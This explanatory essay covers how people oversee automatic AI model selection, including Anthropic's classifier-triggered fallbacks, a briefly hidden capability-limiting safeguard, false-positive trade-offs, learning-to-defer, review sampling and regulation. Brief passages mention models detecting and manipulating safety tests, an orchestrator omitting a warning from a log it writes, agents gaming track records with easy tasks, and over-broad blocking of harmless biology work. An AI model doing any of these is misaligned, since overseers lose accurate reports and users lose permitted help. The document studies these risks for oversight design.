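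Narrow checks work less well when the harm comes from a combination of outputs. In the bank example, a checker could review the market research, the offers and the revenue forecast separately and find nothing wrong. To notice the discrimination, it would have to consider the whole plan and know something about lending law and the people living in each area. It would then need much of the orchestrator's breadth, and the bank would have to ask how far to trust the checker's judgement too.

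## What happens when a safety check decides which model answers?

A fallback is a selector that sends a request to a less capable model when an automatic check flags the request as possibly dangerous. The cascades described earlier instead send difficult requests to a more capable model.

Anthropic built Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, around this idea. Anthropic released the same underlying model as Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend important software, and as Fable 5, with extra checks, to the general public. Anthropic explained that the model was good enough at hacking and biology to help someone cause serious harm. In one test, it predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's shell better than AI systems dedicated to proteins did, although Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained it for the task.

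Carlsmith hoped to make AI safer by building systems that lack dangerous skills. Fallback is meant to achieve a similar result with a general model that has those skills, by having a weaker model answer flagged requests. The protection depends on the check flagging dangerous requests and on the weaker model being unable to complete them. In Anthropic's tests, which didn't include attempts to evade the checks, the checks kept Fable from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

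### How a request changes models

Fable's checks are classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for signs of misuse in every request and in everything else the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns that content the user didn't type can therefore trigger a block. If the chemist asks Fable to tidy the code for a graph, a toxicology report in the same folder could send the request to another model.

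Anthropic later extended the design to newer Opus models, as its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes. The table shows what happened to flagged requests as of October 2026. Distillation means using one model's answers to train another. Frontier LLM development means work on the most advanced large language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them.

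| Subject of the request | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology with possible harmful uses | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
| Frontier LLM development | An Opus model answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
| Distillation | An Opus model answers | Declined | Declined |

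Opus 5 may answer biology questions that Fable may not, because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable of long research projects that could lead to significant risk. Opus 5 still has to hand over some hacking questions. Its safety check is a small two-stage cascade. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe reads the model's internal activity on every request, and a second model judges whatever the probe flags.

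In Anthropic's apps, users see a notice when the model switches and a label showing which model wrote the answer. The conversation then stays on Opus unless the user switches back. Users can turn off automatic switching, but a flagged request then pauses the conversation until they edit the request or send it to a weaker model themselves. They can't overrule the check under either setting. Automatic switching lets an agent working overnight continue without waiting until morning, but the weaker model does the rest of the work.

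When a safety check blocks a request to Fable through Anthropic's API, the developer gets a refusal by default, usually with a category such as cybersecurity or biology. Developers can arrange for Opus to answer instead. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) advises them to check the usage record to see which model answered. After a conversation has moved to Opus, later answers carry no marker of the switch. If several agents share a job, only the one that received the refusal changes models.

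This could mislead a laboratory that runs its own router. If its log recorded the model it requested, Opus's answers would be listed as Fable's, and a router that learned from the log would rate Fable inaccurately.

### What Anthropic hid at launch

The launch announcement listed new checks in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. It promised that users would be told whenever Opus took over. But the model's system card, a 319-page document of safety tests and disclosures, described a fourth safeguard that users would not see.

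This safeguard applied to requests involving frontier LLM development. Willison (2026) quotes the original passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic would make Fable less effective on these requests without telling the user, for example by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity. It would not pass the requests to another model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

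WinBuzzer (2026) calls the hidden safeguard a measure against distillation, but Anthropic's original system card, which is better evidence, lists distillation among the visible safeguards. According to the card, Anthropic also didn't secretly swap one model for another, but the user still got a worse answer than Fable could give, with no sign of the reason.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company acted because it worried about helping other developers build powerful systems without comparable safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. The company's terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models.

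Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden limits "appalling". Jeremy Howard of Fast AI, a research group, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own frontier research. His objection goes beyond secrecy, because a company that decides which requests get its strongest model can hold back competitors in the name of safety, and outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart.

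Anthropic reversed the policy within about two days. It apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and revised the system card on June 11. Flagged requests about frontier LLM development would now go visibly to Opus, and developers would receive a reason for any refusal. Anthropic suspended both versions the next day, after the US government applied export controls. Fable returned on July 1.

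*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes Anthropic's explanation for making the safeguard invisible. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so developers need time to make it robust. It said an invisible safeguard can target requests more narrowly, which let it release Fable quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests flagged by mistake). Anthropic told Goldman that users might see more false positives once the safeguard was visible. Willison welcomed the visibility but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

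Despite its low rate, the hidden version made poor answers hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher asked Fable about training infrastructure and got poor advice. The model might have been bad at the subject, the question might have been unclear, or the safeguard might have weakened the answer. The researcher couldn't tell which, so they couldn't know whether to report a mistake or try a different model. Anyone comparing models on such questions would have had the same problem. With a visible fallback, they can at least set aside the answers that came from Opus.

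### What the fallback rates measure

Anthropic's launch figure of less than 5% is the share of sessions with at least one fallback. The 0.03% figure was an estimate of the share of traffic affected by the hidden safeguard, which involved no fallback. Neither is an error rate, because both include requests that the checks correctly flagged.

The same events can also produce a far lower rate per request than per session. Suppose every session has 100 requests, and one session in 20 contains a single flagged request. Then 5% of sessions have a fallback, but the checks flag only 0.05% of requests. If the flag comes halfway through and the conversation stays on Opus, Opus answers about 2.5% of all requests.

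An average is also a poor guide to any one kind of work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, shows a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, a programming test. Someone whose work resembled that test would have got little from Fable, even if 95% of other people's sessions ran uninterrupted. Several independent organisations said they couldn't fully evaluate Fable because it refused some test prompts or routed them to Opus 4.8.

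### Why the checks flag harmless requests

False positives can outnumber correct flags even when a classifier is accurate, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a classifier catches 99 of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It then flags about 5,000 harmless requests, which make up about 98% of all the requests it flags.

Anthropic also accepts extra false positives on purpose. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the harm if the stronger model answers a harmful request, and *L* the loss if a harmless request goes to the weaker one. If fallback prevents the harm, flagging the request is worthwhile when

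*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

If *H* is 10,000 times as large as *L*, the check should flag any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. An answer from Opus is usually more useful than a refusal, so falling back to Opus makes *L* smaller and justifies flagging more requests. Anthropic sets this trade-off in advance, as with λ in the routing formula, and legitimate users whose requests are flagged bear the loss.

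Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for requests that Anthropic blocks even though they are probably harmless, and says that Fable's margin was much larger than in any earlier launch. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards at launch "a little too trigger-happy".

Before Fable returned in July, Amazon researchers reported a weakness in its cybersecurity check, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported behaviour in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that it would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The gain in safety is less clear, because Anthropic found in its own tests that Opus 4.8 could identify the same software flaws, so sending those requests to Opus would withhold little from users.

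### The biology classifier

Fable launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including harmless ones about health and schoolwork. On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a narrower classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's testing. Fable could now interpret laboratory results, explain symptoms and give healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks.

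The 85% counts fallbacks of every kind, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining fallbacks are mistakes or whether the new classifier misses dangerous requests more often. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful content and on research with both beneficial and harmful uses.

People decided what the classifier should block. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules to allow more harmless uses, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on examples based on the new rules. People oversaw the policy, which the classifier could then apply to each request without waiting for them. But a bad rule affects every request it covers, and in this case people needed weeks to correct it.

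Fable still hands over many legitimate research requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic doesn't recommend it for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic argues that useful and harmful work can look alike. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request to do something similar could come from a drug company or a poisoner, and sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

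Anthropic says it accepts the false positives because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable for everyone by weeks or months. This is a reasonable case for launching with broad checks, especially since biologists could still use Opus, but a weaker one for keeping them, because biologists still go without the stronger model that everyone else has.

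As of October 2026, Anthropic also charges the researchers for biology requests that its classifiers block before any answer appears, and charges separately for the answer from Opus. It says that charging disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that biology is among the categories with the fewest false positives.

Some researchers can avoid this problem by proving who they are. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organisations access to its most capable models with more permissive biology checks. Verification relies on information that a classifier may not find in the request, such as whether the sender works for a real drug company. A laboratory outside the programme, such as the chemist's, would have to use the weaker model for much of its work on toxic compounds.

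### OpenAI's safety routing

OpenAI has used safety checks in the opposite direction, to move conversations to models it expected to handle them better. In September 2025, it announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. A user whose conversation was wrongly flagged would therefore face a longer wait or an unwelcome change of tone, but would not lose access to a stronger model.

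Users could still object to losing the model they had chosen. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that ChatGPT switched models for individual messages and would name the active model if asked. A person in distress may not think to ask, so a label on each answer, as in Anthropic's apps, makes the switch easier to notice. Free and Go users lost this safety routing along with their general router.

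For cybersecurity, OpenAI adopted a fallback closer to Anthropic's. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. If its systems flagged a request as a cybersecurity risk, OpenAI could send that request to the less capable GPT-5.2 instead. Security professionals could verify their identity to regain access to the newer model.

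## How can people oversee choices they do not make themselves?

A laboratory can oversee its selector much as Anthropic's staff oversaw Fable's biology classifier. People decide beforehand which systems the selector may use and when it must refer a choice to a person, and they examine some of its choices afterwards.

### A list of approved systems

The head of the laboratory can start by listing the systems that the selector may use and what it may use each one for. The entry for the coding model might give its version, its permitted work (repairing and testing analysis code), the folders it can read, the person who approved it and the date its approval expires. The selector then can't send work to a model left over from an old trial, or send the coding model questions about toxic compounds.

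A list of approved models goes out of date when a developer changes a model but keeps its name. The laboratory would then be using a system that nobody there had approved. It can limit the problem by setting expiry dates and by running the same test requests every week to see whether the answers have changed.

A list of individual systems also leaves out dangerous combinations, such as a chemistry model that can specify a reagent and a correspondence model that can order it. The list therefore needs to show which systems may pass work to each other.

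*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how AI agents should hand work to each other and to people, describes registries that record each agent's skills, past results and availability. Tomašev et al. doubt that central registries will scale and prefer markets in which agents bid for tasks. Their concern applies to networks with agents from many companies, but a laboratory with three models can easily keep a registry. They also warn that an agent could improve its record by accepting only easy tasks, so the registry should show the difficulty of each system's past tasks as well as its success rate.

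### Limits that the selector can't trade away

A router picks the model with the highest score, so if a risk only lowers the score, enough extra quality can outweigh it. Suppose the laboratory subtracts 0.1 from the score of any model that lacks approval for toxic compounds. The router will still pick an unapproved model if its predicted success rate is 95% and the approved model's is 80%. A hard limit removes the unapproved model before the router compares scores, as RouteAlign does with models that lack a required tool.

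Bhatt and colleagues write such a limit as a function that equals 1 if a system may do a task and 0 if it may not. In their example, the function is 1 if the task isn't high-risk or if a person does it, so high-risk tasks always go to people, however well an AI scores. They acknowledge that accuracy falls when a limit excludes the best system. If an unapproved model would succeed on 94% of questions about toxic compounds and the approved one on 90%, the limit gives the laboratory four more failures per 100 such questions.

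Tomašev and colleagues argue that some limits, which they call "safety floors", should apply to everyone, because competing agents will otherwise skip checks to be faster and cheaper. They give payments and health data as examples. They also propose that an agent should pass on only the permissions that a subtask needs. An orchestrator with access to every file in the laboratory might let the coding model read only one simulation folder, so that anyone who tricked the coding model would gain little.

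Hard limits work only if the software recognises the cases they cover. It may not recognise an order for a toxic substance if the request is only to "reorder item 4471". Limits on one model's access can also be bypassed through another model. The chemistry model has no mail account, but the correspondence model could still copy the chemistry model's text into an order. The laboratory could therefore require a person to approve any order that uses the chemistry model's output.

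### Learning to defer

A selector can also decide case by case whether to involve a person. In "learning to defer", developers train a model to pass a case to a person when its own expected error is high enough to justify the cost of asking. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that if asking is free and all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the model. With a cost of asking, the rule becomes: defer if

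*m* > *h* + *c*

where *m* is the model's chance of being wrong, *h* is the person's, and *c* is the cost of asking, measured as a fraction of the cost of one error. If the person is never wrong, the model should ask whenever its expected error exceeds the cost of asking.

This rule can also account for the stakes. Suppose the model would be wrong 8% of the time and the chemist 3%, and asking the chemist costs $5 of their time. If an error only spoils a $5 plot, asking saves an average of 0.05 × $5 = $0.25, less than the $5 it costs. If an error leads to a wrong order that costs $2,000, asking saves an average of $100.

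Mozannar and Sontag trained a model to do its task and, as part of the same training, to defer to a person, by adding "ask the person" to its possible answers. For example, an image classifier with ten labels gets an eleventh output. Training rewards the classifier for choosing that output on images the person labelled correctly, so it can specialise in the images that people find hard. The method therefore needs records of people's answers, although the researchers could estimate some missing ones.

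The method was tested on photographs that crowdworkers had already labelled, and an average person was simulated by drawing from those labels. The simulated person scored 95.2% alone and 96.3% together with the model. The model answered 52% of the photos and got 99.2% of those right. This means the person got about 93% of the remaining photos right, so the model had probably passed on the harder ones. Accuracy rose by only about one point, but the person had to label only about half the photos. A rival method, which estimated the model's and the person's confidence separately and compared them, scored 95.1%.

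*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) extends the problem to experts who vary, which is closer to a laboratory where different people are on duty. In language-model routing, however, "escalation" often does not involve people. In Moslem and Kelleher's survey, it means passing a request to a larger model. An organisation buying a router with an escalation feature should therefore check who or what receives the difficult cases.

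### What the selector keeps from people

A selector that chooses which cases to refer to a person also determines which cases nobody reviews. Suppose it estimates that the chemistry model misreads 3% of spectra of a certain type, but the true figure is 30%. It doesn't refer those spectra to the chemist, so the chemist never corrects the misreadings and the estimate never improves. The laboratory's records could look excellent because they would show every case the chemist examined and none of the cases the selector wrongly left unreviewed.

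In one of Mozannar and Sontag's experiments, an older method learned never to refer cases to the person. During training, the classifier's measured loss fell towards zero while the person's stayed the same, so referring a case never appeared to improve the results.

The way a system assigns cases can also undo the benefit of a fair reviewer. Mozannar and Sontag had a classifier and a simulated expert flag hateful or offensive tweets. The classifier wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, by 22.6 percentage points, while the expert's gap was only 3 points. When the confidence-comparing method decided which tweets went to the expert, the gap for the whole system was 44.9 points, even though the classifier and the expert hadn't changed. Mozannar and Sontag's own method didn't do significantly better on this measure.

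To keep a person's trust, a selector can choose which advice they see. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, trained one model to agree with people where they feel confident and another to be right where they feel unsure. The selector shows the advice of whichever model is more confident, and the person makes the final decision. The idea is that people will stop listening to an AI when they need help if it contradicts them when they feel sure.

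This arrangement raised the combined accuracy of the person and AI by up to 9% compared with a standard AI. The test used real data on people's accuracy and confidence, but Amin and colleagues used a mathematical model to predict when people would follow advice. In that model, a confident person never changes their mind, so hiding a disagreement from them does no harm. A real chemist might reconsider, but would lose the chance if the selector showed only the AI model that agreed with them.

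One remedy is to show people some of the cases that the selector would have handled alone. If the laboratory picked one in 50 of its 300 daily requests at random, the chemist would get six extra cases a day. But if ten requests a day involved the misread type of spectrum, the chemist would on average see one every five days and the first error after about 17 days.

If the selector asks people much more often, it brings back the problems of per-task choice, which are delays and approvals given by tired people. Tomašev and colleagues suggest letting routine requests pass and requiring more effort for uncertain or unexpected ones, for example a written justification. A justification is harder to give without thinking than a click, but it also takes longer, so the selector still has to keep these requests rare.

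### Disclosure and logs

Disclosure lets a user see immediately which system acted, and the dispute over Fable's hidden safeguard showed why users want this. To look for patterns later, the laboratory would need a log of each request, the systems that the limits excluded, the scores of the rest, the system that the selector requested and the one that answered. The head of the laboratory could then discover that the selector had stopped using the chemistry model after an update, or that a fallback had answered half the questions about toxins.

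A language-model selector can also write down why it made a choice, but this is weaker evidence. Tomašev and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what happens inside it. A separate program that records the messages between systems is safer, because an orchestrator that drops the chemistry model's warning from its report could also leave it out of a log it writes itself.

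Longer chains of delegation are harder to follow. If agent A gives work to B, and B passes part of it to C, A may have no access to C. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B should check C's work and send A a signed summary, while A checks that B is good at checking. The signature proves who wrote the summary, but the summary can still be wrong.

Another proposal is to add "liability firebreaks" to a chain of agents. These are points where an agent must either accept liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and get new authority from a person. Since an AI can't pay damages, a company would presumably have to accept the liability. Without such arrangements, the blame may fall on someone with little control, a position known as a "moral crumple zone". A chemist who is officially responsible for 300 choices a day but sees only six of them would be in that position.

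### Reviewing a sample

A person who can't read the whole log can read a random part of it. If a share *r* of all choices is bad and somebody reviews *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one bad choice is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If one choice in 1,000 is bad, a review of 3,000 choices has a 95% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one bad choice. The table gives the approximate number of choices to review for a 95% chance at other rates, and the time this would take at 30 seconds per choice.

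| Bad choices | Reviews needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2.5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2,500 hours |

Sampling is therefore a poor way to find rare disasters, though it finds common faults well. It also suits large operators better than small ones. A company whose selector makes a million choices a day can find a one-in-1,000 fault by reviewing 3,000 of them, or 0.3%. To review as many, the laboratory would have to check every choice for ten days, or 60 a week for almost a year.

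If reviewers check 3,000 choices and find no bad ones, the true rate of bad choices is probably below one in 1,000. The company with a million choices a day could still have hundreds of bad ones every day.

The 95% figure also assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad choice they see. A reviewer who notices only half of them has a 78% chance of finding at least one in 3,000 reviews. If reviewers noticed only 13.6% of bad choices, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, the chance would be about 34%. A reviewer with the log and no deadline may do better, but only by spending more than 30 seconds on each choice.

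Reviewers can save time by concentrating on risky requests. Suppose one choice in 1,000 is bad, and 90% of the bad choices occur in the 10% of requests that involve toxic compounds or outgoing orders. The rate of bad choices among those requests is then nine in 1,000, and reviewing about 330 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. The laboratory should still review some of the other requests, and a person or a simple program should draw the sample. If the selector supplied only the cases it rated as uncertain, reviewers would miss the mistakes it made with high confidence.

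### A second selector

Another way to find cases worth reading is to run a second selector on the same requests, without acting on its choices, and note where the two disagree. A person then decides which selector is right in each case, so the laboratory doesn't need a third AI to do it.

Selectors disagree too often for people to review every disagreement. If they differed on 70% of requests, as some equally accurate routers did in Lu and colleagues' tests, the laboratory would have to examine 210 disagreements a day, and most of them might not matter. It would do better to compare the selectors on a narrower question, such as whether a request involves a toxic compound.

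A second selector, like an orchestrator's checkers, helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, so it should use a different base model and be trained on different records. It could even be a plain list of toxic compounds and their catalogue numbers.

### One request from start to finish

The chemist asks the laboratory's orchestrator to find out why simulated and measured yields disagree, and to reorder a toxic solvent if the current batch is contaminated. The approved list contains the chemistry, coding and correspondence models, and a general model that the head of the laboratory hasn't approved for toxic compounds. Because the request names the solvent, a hard limit rules out the general model for this task.

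The orchestrator sends the spectra to the chemistry model and the simulation to the coding model, giving each only the files it needs. By seven o'clock, the chemistry model has reported probable contamination and the coding model has found a rounding error. The orchestrator concludes that the solvent is the cause and proposes an order. It estimates an 8% chance that this is wrong, compared with 3% for the chemist, and a wrong order would cost $2,000. It therefore holds the order until morning and continues other work.

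The next day, the chemist sees the proposed order with both models' original answers attached, as the laboratory's rules require. The rounding error could explain most of the difference in yields, so the chemist measures again before ordering anything.

A second selector also read the request and would have given the spectra to the coding model, which has been better at spectra since its last update. That choice wouldn't have changed anyone's access to mail or toxic compounds, so the disagreement goes into a file for Friday's review. A random sample of 60 of the week's 1,500 choices would have had only a 4% chance of including this one. Because the disagreement is in the file, the reviewer tests both models on stored spectra and changes the coding model's entry on the approved list.

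Two small changes would have made the arrangement fail. If the chemist had asked for "item 4471", the hard limit might not have caught the solvent. And if the orchestrator had estimated its own chance of error at 3%, it would have calculated no benefit from asking, and the order would have gone out that evening. A rule that a person must approve every order for a toxic compound doesn't depend on that estimate, and if the rule includes catalogue numbers, it doesn't depend on the chemist's wording either.

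### What DeepMind's proposal would mean for people

*Intelligent AI Delegation* examines how an AI agent should choose who does a task, and covers people as choosers, workers and overseers. Overseers would need training to judge what AI systems can do and recognise how they fail. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest sometimes giving people work that an AI could do more efficiently, because a chemist who never reads a spectrum will gradually lose the ability to judge the chemistry model's readings.

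The proposal has not been tested in experiments and leaves open how many agents one expert can oversee reliably. Many of its mechanisms, such as automatically enforced contracts and cryptographic proofs of completed work, are designed for markets where agents from different owners don't trust each other. Tomašev and colleagues accept that these would add cost and delay, and that short, routine tasks might have to run without them. Their simplest advice is more useful to a laboratory. Software can reassign a failed task automatically if its effects are reversible, but should stop or call a person if the task is critical and irreversible.

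### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provider must build suitable oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the organisation that uses it.

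These requirements do not apply yet because the EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026. The rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. For AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. The law firm CMS attributes the postponement to delays in standards, guidance and the creation of national authorities.

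Article 14 doesn't mention automatic selection. Bhatt and colleagues' example is stricter than the article because it sends every high-risk task to a person. The article generally lets an AI produce a result as long as people can oversee and overrule it. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although some uses by police and border authorities are exempt.

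The general duties could still affect selectors. For example, an employer's software might send each job application to one of three screening models and show a recruiter only the score. The recruiter can overrule the score, but will struggle to interpret it correctly if one model is strict and another lenient. A regulator could reasonably conclude that the recruiter has to know which model produced the score, but the article doesn't settle this.

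Article 14 also requires that overseers can "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on automatic output. A recruiter who has 200 scores to check by lunchtime may be aware of this tendency and still rely on the scores too much.

### US guidance on bank models

American banks have managed similar problems for years because they use statistical models to set prices, approve loans and detect fraud. On April 17, 2026, three federal regulators replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which describes practices much like those a laboratory would need. Banks keep an inventory of models, test each one (normally before its first use), and compare its output with what later happened. They also look for risks shared by models that rely on the same data or assumptions.

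The guidance calls people's role in this "effective challenge". Reviewers need enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. The last condition is easy to overlook in a laboratory, where the Friday reviewer may be a junior researcher who can't change the head's rules.

The guidance doesn't discuss selectors, but its definition of a model seems to cover only some of them. The definition includes statistical methods and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so a small trained classifier that chooses among credit models would probably count. It excludes fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI, which puts a language-model orchestrator outside the guidance's scope even though it carries more of the risks of selection than a classifier or fixed rules.

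The guidance isn't binding, even for the models it covers. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

In *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, US bank regulators said they would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The Financial Express reported in *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* that in June regulators were questioning banks about AI but had not yet told them what to do.

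Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes the OCC as saying that banks may consider using more generative and agentic AI for "material financial decisions". For now, the footnote leaves each bank to decide on suitable controls through its own risk management, so a bank that lets an orchestrator choose among its models has to write the orchestrator's rules itself.

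## When is human oversight of selection worth its cost?

A bank that writes its own rules for an orchestrator also has to decide how much human checking to pay for. Harmful choices will get through if there is too little, but too much will lead staff to work around the checks or customers to move to a faster bank. Hubinger (2020) makes a similar point about AI safety in general in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Doing nothing would be quite safe, but he calls it as unacceptable as an unsafe plan because it wouldn't improve on what would have happened anyway.

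### Which costs count

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) splits the cost of making an AI system safer into three parts. A performance tax is a loss of quality compared with the less safe system. A development tax is the effort and money spent on safety work, such as researchers' time and computing. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to make a trained model safe enough to release.

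Hubinger calls a method training-competitive if a team that is ahead of its rivals can use it without losing its lead, and performance-competitive if the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. Both writers were discussing how to build models, but the costs of overseeing a selector fit roughly into their categories.

| Cost of overseeing a selector | Leike | Hubinger |
|---|---|---|
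| Writing rules and testing models for the approved list | Development | Training |
| Waiting until a new model passes the tests | Time to deployment | Training |
| Delay while a person chooses or approves | Performance | Performance |
| A worse answer because a person or rule picked the wrong model | Performance | Performance |

The laboratory waits only once for a new model to pass its tests, but it waits for the chemist's approval every time a choice is made. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* treats date, or how soon a system is ready, separately from performance and cost. One of its examples is training AIs to have human values, which might perform very well at a reasonable cost but take longer to get working.

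One-off costs become easier to bear as an organisation grows. Leike guesses that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost roughly 5% to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3, and that a model ten times larger would have needed a similar effort. This work took about nine months for GPT-3, but by the time he wrote, OpenAI could do it within three months by reusing data and code. A laboratory can likewise reuse its test requests when the next model arrives, but the chemist will still spend 30 seconds on each choice.

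Leike suggests measuring a performance tax by the extra computing a safer system needs to match the performance of a less safe one. If the safer system has to answer every request twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. Extra computing doesn't reduce the time a chemist spends reading, so it makes more sense to measure human delay by comparing times. Choosing once per task added 7.5% to the invented 400-second task, and choosing before every call added 300%. Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch providers.

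### A break-even rule

A human check on a selector's choice pays for itself when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the choice is harmful, *d* is the share of harmful choices that the person catches, *L* is the loss from a harmful choice, and *c* is the cost of the check. That cost includes the person's time, the delay and any good choices the person overrides by mistake.

Suppose a check takes one minute of a person's time at $60 an hour, which is $1, and the delay costs another 50 cents. The person also wrongly overrides one in 100 good choices, at $50 each, which adds about 50 cents per check on average. Each check then costs $2. If the person catches half of the harmful choices and each harmful choice could lose $10,000, the check is worth its cost when more than 1 in 2,500 choices are harmful. If the possible loss is only $100, more than 4% of choices have to be harmful.

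The result depends heavily on how often people catch harmful choices. The table shows how high *p* must be for the $2 check to be worth its cost. The second row uses the share of Anthropic's testers who refused a dangerous command, and the third uses the approximate share who refused after 50 or more prompts.

| Harmful choices caught | $100 loss | $10,000 loss | $1 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|
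| 50% | 4% | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 250,000 |
| 13.6% | 15% | 1 in 680 | 1 in 68,000 |
| 5% | 40% | 1 in 250 | 1 in 25,000 |

A cheaper check can be worthwhile even if it catches much less. Reviewing the selection rules for an hour once every 1,000 tasks costs 6 cents per task at the same wage. If each harmful choice would lose $100 and the review prevents only 10% of them, it is worth doing when *p* is above 0.6%.

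A check that breaks even may still be worse than another option. With a $10,000 loss and a *p* of 1 in 1,000, the review saves an average of $1 per task and costs 6 cents, for a net gain of 94 cents. The individual check saves $5 and costs $2, for a net gain of $3. The laboratory should use the cheap review for small losses and add individual checks where the losses are large.

### Where the rule breaks down

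The laboratory rarely knows *p*, the probability that a check will catch a harmful choice. To show with 95% confidence that checking for $10,000 losses isn't worth $2 per check, it would have to make about 15,000 checks without catching any harmful choices, at a cost of $30,000. For $1 million losses, it would need 1.5 million such checks, costing $3 million. The proof always costs about three times the loss, because a larger loss justifies checking at a proportionally lower *p*, and ruling out a lower *p* takes proportionally more checks. Automated tests are cheaper, but they only cover the harms somebody thought to test for.

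A selector may also behave differently when somebody is watching. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic expects to keep making a strong case that its models won't commit serious sabotage. But it doesn't guarantee that it can, because models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. A selector that made one harmful choice in 100,000 during tests and one in 1,000 in ordinary work would look 100 times safer than it is. Checking a random sample from the log helps because the selector has already made its choices by then, but those choices may also have already caused harm.

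*d* falls as people check more choices, but the rule treats it as fixed. Suppose a chemist who checks all 300 of the day's choices catches 10% of the harmful ones, but would catch 50% of the harmful ones among 20 if those were the only choices to check. If the 20 riskiest requests contain 80% of the harmful choices, checking only those would catch 40% of all harmful choices, which is four times as many for a fifteenth of the work.

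Errors can also arrive together. If an update makes the selector misread one type of request, it might send 100 wrong orders in a night. The average loss per task could be the same as for 100 separate mistakes over ten years, but the laboratory would have to pay for them all at once. An early check is then worth more than the rule implies. A person who has a 50% chance of catching each wrong order will find the fault by the second order on average, and can stop the other 98. But if the person doesn't recognise that type of mistake, checking every order won't help.

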